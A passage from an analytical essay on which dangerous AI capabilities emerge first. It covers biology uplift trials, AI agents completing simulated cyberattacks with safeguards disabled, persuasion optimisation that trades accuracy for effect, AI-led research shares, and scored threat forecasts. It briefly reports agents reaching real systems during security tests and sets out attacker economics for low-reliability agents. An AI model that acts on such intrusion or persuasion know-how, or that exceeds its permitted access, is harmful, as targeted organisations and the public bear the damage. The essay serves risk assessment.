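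The remaining explanation is that models learned a lot of biology from textbooks and papers before anyone trained them against an automatic checker. If so, AI should help novices a good deal with written plans and much less with laboratory work.

### Help on paper and help in the laboratory

Controlled trials show roughly this pattern. In a trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of the participants used GPT-4 and half had only the internet. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. By May 2025 the effect on written tasks was much larger. In Anthropic's trial, participants who used Claude Opus 4 to draft a plan for acquiring a biological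 weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.

Laboratory results were weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, including growing cells, over the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks simulated the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

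Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so this result can hardly distinguish a useless model from a fairly helpful one. The individual tasks are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. Across the pooled tasks, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but plausible values ranged from 0.74 to 2.6.

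In mid-2025, then, AI was clearly useful for planning and at most modestly useful for novices' practical work. We would expect this if the biology ratings came mainly from knowledge that models learned in pretraining. Part of the forecast also still holds, because the ability to help somebody succeed in a laboratory was not yet evident when the safeguards arrived. But the models in these trials are more than a year old, so the laboratory result is not evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The models in a new trial might also be out of date by the time it finished.

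### Exploits came before intrusions

The record within cybersecurity fits the forecast better. Heelan's agents were writing exploits for a previously unknown flaw in January 2026. The first public model to complete AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, did so in April. The first to complete the better-secured Zero Energy was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. No public test has yet shown an agent getting through a network defended by an active security team.

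The delay between these steps was short. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor on real software and hardware and, separately, on whole attacks that required planning and recovery from mistakes. Success rose from 17% to 39% on the hard real-system challenges and from 27% to 59% on the whole attacks, so the odds of success tripled on the first and nearly quadrupled on the second. Agents were therefore improving at least as quickly on long attacks as on finding and exploiting flaws, though neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, which Irregular calls Elite.

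Agents have also entered real systems by accident. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most used basic methods, such as using passwords or keys left exposed. These cases show that agents can get into poorly protected systems, which is easier than the capability in the table.

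### Persuasion and its slow oracle

Researchers can check whether an argument persuades people by asking for their opinions before and after they read it. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), AISI's researchers and academic colleagues did this with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models.

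The researchers then built a quick substitute for this slow check by training a separate model on past conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. A chatbot could then write several replies and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. Further training of this general kind increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompts increased it by up to 27%. Making the underlying model larger helped less, adding about 1.6 percentage points to the average change of opinion for each tenfold increase in training computation.

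This supports the idea that even a noisy check helps AI improve. However, the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. Persuasive falsehoods are false accepts if the goal is to inform the public, but a propagandist would still count them as successes.

People are also harder to supply in large numbers than automatic checks. DeepSeek's program checked about 5.3 million answers in one training run, nearly 70 times the number of participants in all of the persuasion experiments. A survey straight after a conversation can also overstate the lasting effect. When the researchers contacted people again a month later, a little over a third of the original effect remained. The participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, whereas a real campaign has to get people's attention first, and a chatbot's skill in conversation doesn't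 help with that.

The forecast put persuasion fourth, yet models were measurably persuasive in 2025, before agents could reliably exploit unknown flaws. Like advice on biology, persuasion draws on skills that models gain from reading large amounts of text. The safeguard dates can't be used to place persuasion in the order, because in April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the categories its policy tracks. Changing opinions in an experiment is also much easier than changing an election, and there is no comparable evidence that AI can change an election. The early results therefore count against a simple ranking by ease of checking, but they don't show that models are capable of the dangerous form of persuasion.

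### How much AI research does AI lead?

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of AI's role in AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading a project is hard to distinguish from assisting with it, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, a rise this steep is unlikely to be only a measurement error.

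Claude's share of the coding is much higher, at over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's account of an October securities filing. The difference fits the forecast, because code can usually be checked quickly and research leadership usually can't. However, the two percentages measure different things, and the share of research that Claude leads has grown so fast that the difference may not last.

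Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research divides AI development work more finely, by how cheaply companies can check it. They can cheaply check whether an agent has built an internal tool, made a precisely described experiment run faster, or found a way of prompting a model that improves its score on a good benchmark. They can't cheaply check changes to a full-scale training run, because measuring the effect takes another expensive run. Building training environments for other AIs falls in between, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is sound and unclear how much harm a flawed one does.

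This limits how much the easy parts can speed up the whole. If AI makes a share s of the work a times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − s + s/a).

If 40% of research work is easy to check and AI does that part ten times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of only 1.56. Even if AI did that 40% instantly, the factor would be 1.67, because the other 60% would still take people as long as before. Greenblatt likewise expects a moderate speed-up before companies run into another bottleneck.

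He also describes a way around the limit. If AI became extraordinarily good at checkable work, companies could change how they do research and learn from huge numbers of small experiments instead of a few large ones. The formula would then be wrong, since it assumes the mix of work stays the same. So AI that is still poor at judgment could greatly speed up a company's research, but only if small experiments are informative about large models.

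### One success in many attempts

Another reason to expect some dangerous capabilities early, separate from how AI learns, is that attackers can use agents that fail too often for legitimate work. An agent that completes one accounting job in a thousand is worthless, because the client has to find the good one and pay for the damage done by the rest. An attacker who sends an agent with the same success rate against 10,000 companies breaks into about ten. The failed attempts do the attacker little harm, and the successes are easy to recognise.

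Real attackers seem to be using agents in this way. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers mostly combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC thinks these tools are faster, more thorough and cheaper than unaided human attackers. The weaknesses they exploit are not new, but an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

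Defenders can weaken this advantage by learning from failed attacks. Suppose an attacker uses the same tool against many targets, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of leading defenders to recognise and block the tool everywhere. The expected number of successes before that happens is

p/((1 − p) × d).

With p at 0.1% and d at 1%, the attacker can expect only 0.1 successes, so most campaigns end with nothing. If defenders share information badly and d is 0.01%, the attacker can expect ten. A more skilled agent with p at 10% can expect 11 even with d at 1%. Low reliability is therefore enough only while defenders are slow or inattentive. The NCSC finds the current tools noisy and easy to detect, which helps defenders for now. But attacks that nobody noticed wouldn't appear in its evidence, and it warns that later tools may focus more on stealth.

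The argument also depends on which harm the attacker wants. A criminal willing to extort any company needs only one success among many targets, while a state that wants to shut down a particular power grid has to succeed against that grid. Somebody trying to make a biological weapon can't make thousands of attempts, since each takes time and materials and may attract attention. A propagandist who changes one mind in a thousand has achieved very little, so persuasion needs a decent average effect. The argument is strongest for opportunistic cybercrime, which the forecast already placed early because its success is easy to check.

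Using AI for defence is difficult because defenders lack the attacker's clear sign of success. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, points out that they also have to act on live systems. A faulty repair can disconnect a company's staff just as an attack would, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Martin summarises the questions that the NCSC gives defenders, including how far an automated action reaches and whether they can reverse it. These questions are similar to the conditions in the table above, and defence meets those conditions poorly.

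Restrictions on the best models give defenders some time. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so its results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. The restrictions help only until open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight.

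If that delay still holds, an open model with roughly GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability should appear between January and April 2027. AISI warns against assuming it does, because when it made its comparison, no open model had yet matched the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### Published forecasts and how they have done

The NCSC has published threat forecasts since January 2024 and uses fixed terms for probability. "Unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, and "highly likely" 80% to 90%. An "unlikely" event should happen about three times in ten, so one such event doesn't show that the forecasters did a bad job.

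In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the NCSC forecast how AI would help attackers over the following two years. It expected AI to help most with writing deceptive messages, especially for unskilled attackers. For malware and exploits, it saw a realistic possibility of improvement for the most capable states. It expected minimal improvement for organised criminals and moderate improvement for novices, who started from a low base. It expected AI to give minimal or no help with moving through a network after breaking in.

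This forecast held up well for most of its term but was going out of date by the end. Heelan published his agents' exploits in January 2026, the month the forecast expired. By then he could also cite Anthropic's report that a Chinese hacking team had used Anthropic's models to orchestrate attacks. That report suggests that the forecast of minimal help with moving through networks was too low for the most capable attackers.

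The NCSC had thought that a shortage of good training data would hold back AI malware, and that only some states might have enough. It could not easily have foreseen how much developers would gain from oracles, which automatically check whether an exploit works. A company with an oracle can have a model generate and test its own attempts, so it needs far fewer examples written by people.

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, reversed the emphasis and named finding and exploiting flaws as the most important coming development, which now looks right. NCSC also expected AI to improve existing methods rather than create new ones, and the attacks the agency described in November 2026 fit that expectation well.

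Its judgment that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 is in more doubt. The Zero Energy results show that models can carry out a long attack by themselves, but the network they attacked was one that nobody was guarding. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC does not regard these results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The NCSC thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, though defenders could probably detect the attack.

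In June 2026, the cyber agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months. Computer Weekly interpreted this as a warning that attacks using powerful models might be months away (*AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). In September, attacks had still not risen to match the record number of software repairs, but by November the NCSC was reporting a rise. The warning was right about timing, but the fundamental change the agencies feared has not happened, because attacks so far have become more numerous rather than different in kind.

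The NCSC's current forecasts run to 2028. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that the agency considers a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware highly likely by then. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* adds that the NCSC thinks attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale. Both forecasts are modest compared with what agents can already do in tests, because they concern attackers using AI against weak targets. The ransomware forecast will be hard to score, since almost any malware written in 2028 might involve some use of AI.

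Greenblatt defines parity in a field as the point where an organisation would do better to dismiss all its human workers than to go back to the AI of 2020. In April 2026 he gave a 30% chance that the leading AI company would reach parity in AI research by the end of 2028. He gave about a 26% chance of full automation of that research, meaning that dismissing all the human workers would slow it by only about 5%. His median date for parity was early 2031 in AI research and late 2034 in everything needed to maintain the AI industry and win wars, including factories and mining. Ajeya Cotra, whose definitions he borrowed, had medians of early 2030 and mid-2032 for similar milestones.

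He also gave a median forecast of about 1.75 years for AI to go from parity in AI research to beating top human experts at remote work generally. AI research would then come before economically broad capability, as the claim about order predicts, but by less than two years. His median dates for the two events are twice as far apart, at about three and a half years. Both figures can be right because each date has a long tail of late possibilities, which pushes the later median back further.

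| Forecast | Due | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, 2024: deceptive messages benefit most, exploits still need human experts | January 2026 | Mostly right, but failing as it expired |
| NCSC, 2024: little or no help with moving through networks | January 2026 | Probably too low for capable states |
| NCSC, 2025: finding and exploiting flaws is the most important change | 2027 | Looks right |
| NCSC, 2025: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely | 2027 | Open, but less safe than it looked |
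| Greenblatt, 2026: 50% time horizon of years to decades on easily checked software needing few new ideas | End of 2026 | Probably right |
| Greenblatt, 2026: AI at least several years from using expensive resources as well as top experts | No fixed date | Probably wrong |
| NCSC, 2026: AI-powered ransomware attack on critical infrastructure highly likely | 2028 | Not due |
| Greenblatt, 2026: 30% chance of parity in AI research | End of 2028 | Not due |

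The first of Greenblatt's two forecasts about skill may never get a precise score, because METR can't measure horizons of years. But Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean was a fully checkable task on which mathematicians had already spent years. For the second forecast, Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best of 24 recruited experts on each of eight research tasks. Across the eight tasks, Claude got 2.3 times as much from its experimental computing power. Eight tasks cover much less than a research career, and the experts may not have been the best in the world. Even so, the result came only six months after Greenblatt's forecast.

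The NCSC and Greenblatt both expected skills with slow or expensive checks to take longer than they did, and Greenblatt had previously underestimated progress on easily checked skills as well. The delays between capabilities in the table will therefore probably be short.

### What to watch

Heelan proposed that the early sign for network intrusion would be companies selling agents, built on general-purpose models, that keep large computer systems running without human help. In January, Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated this work.

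But the sign could come too late. A company that sells such an agent has to answer for every outage, and its customers may insist on human approval long after the agent stops needing it. Intruders don't have to worry about damaging somebody else's database unless the damage gives them away. The two Astra models solved Zero Energy when there was no public sign that companies had handed their production systems over to agents. The sign may lag behind the capability, or Zero Energy may have been much easier than a real intrusion because it had no defenders.

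AISI's planned tests with active defences would distinguish between these possibilities. The most informative measurement would be the share of runs in which an agent reaches its goal before anyone detects it. AISI will have to build these tests quickly, because Zero Energy took five months to build and GPT-6 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it.

The best sign that less capable groups could carry out attacks would be an open-weight model that completes The Last Ones or Zero Energy, since nobody can withdraw such a model or restrict who uses it. A sustained rise in the share of known flaws that attackers exploit would suggest that they were gaining on defenders.

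In AI research, the share of work that AI leads is more informative than the share of code it writes, which is already close to its maximum. That measure would be more convincing if an outside evaluator did the rating instead of the company's own models.

Researchers need to run repeated laboratory trials in biology with current models. If novices with AI began to complete whole sequences of practical work much more often than novices with the internet, the gap between advice and practice would be closing. Automated laboratories could also move biology from the bottom of the table, because an AI system that could order experiments and read the results without human help would be able to check its work faster and repeat experiments more cheaply.
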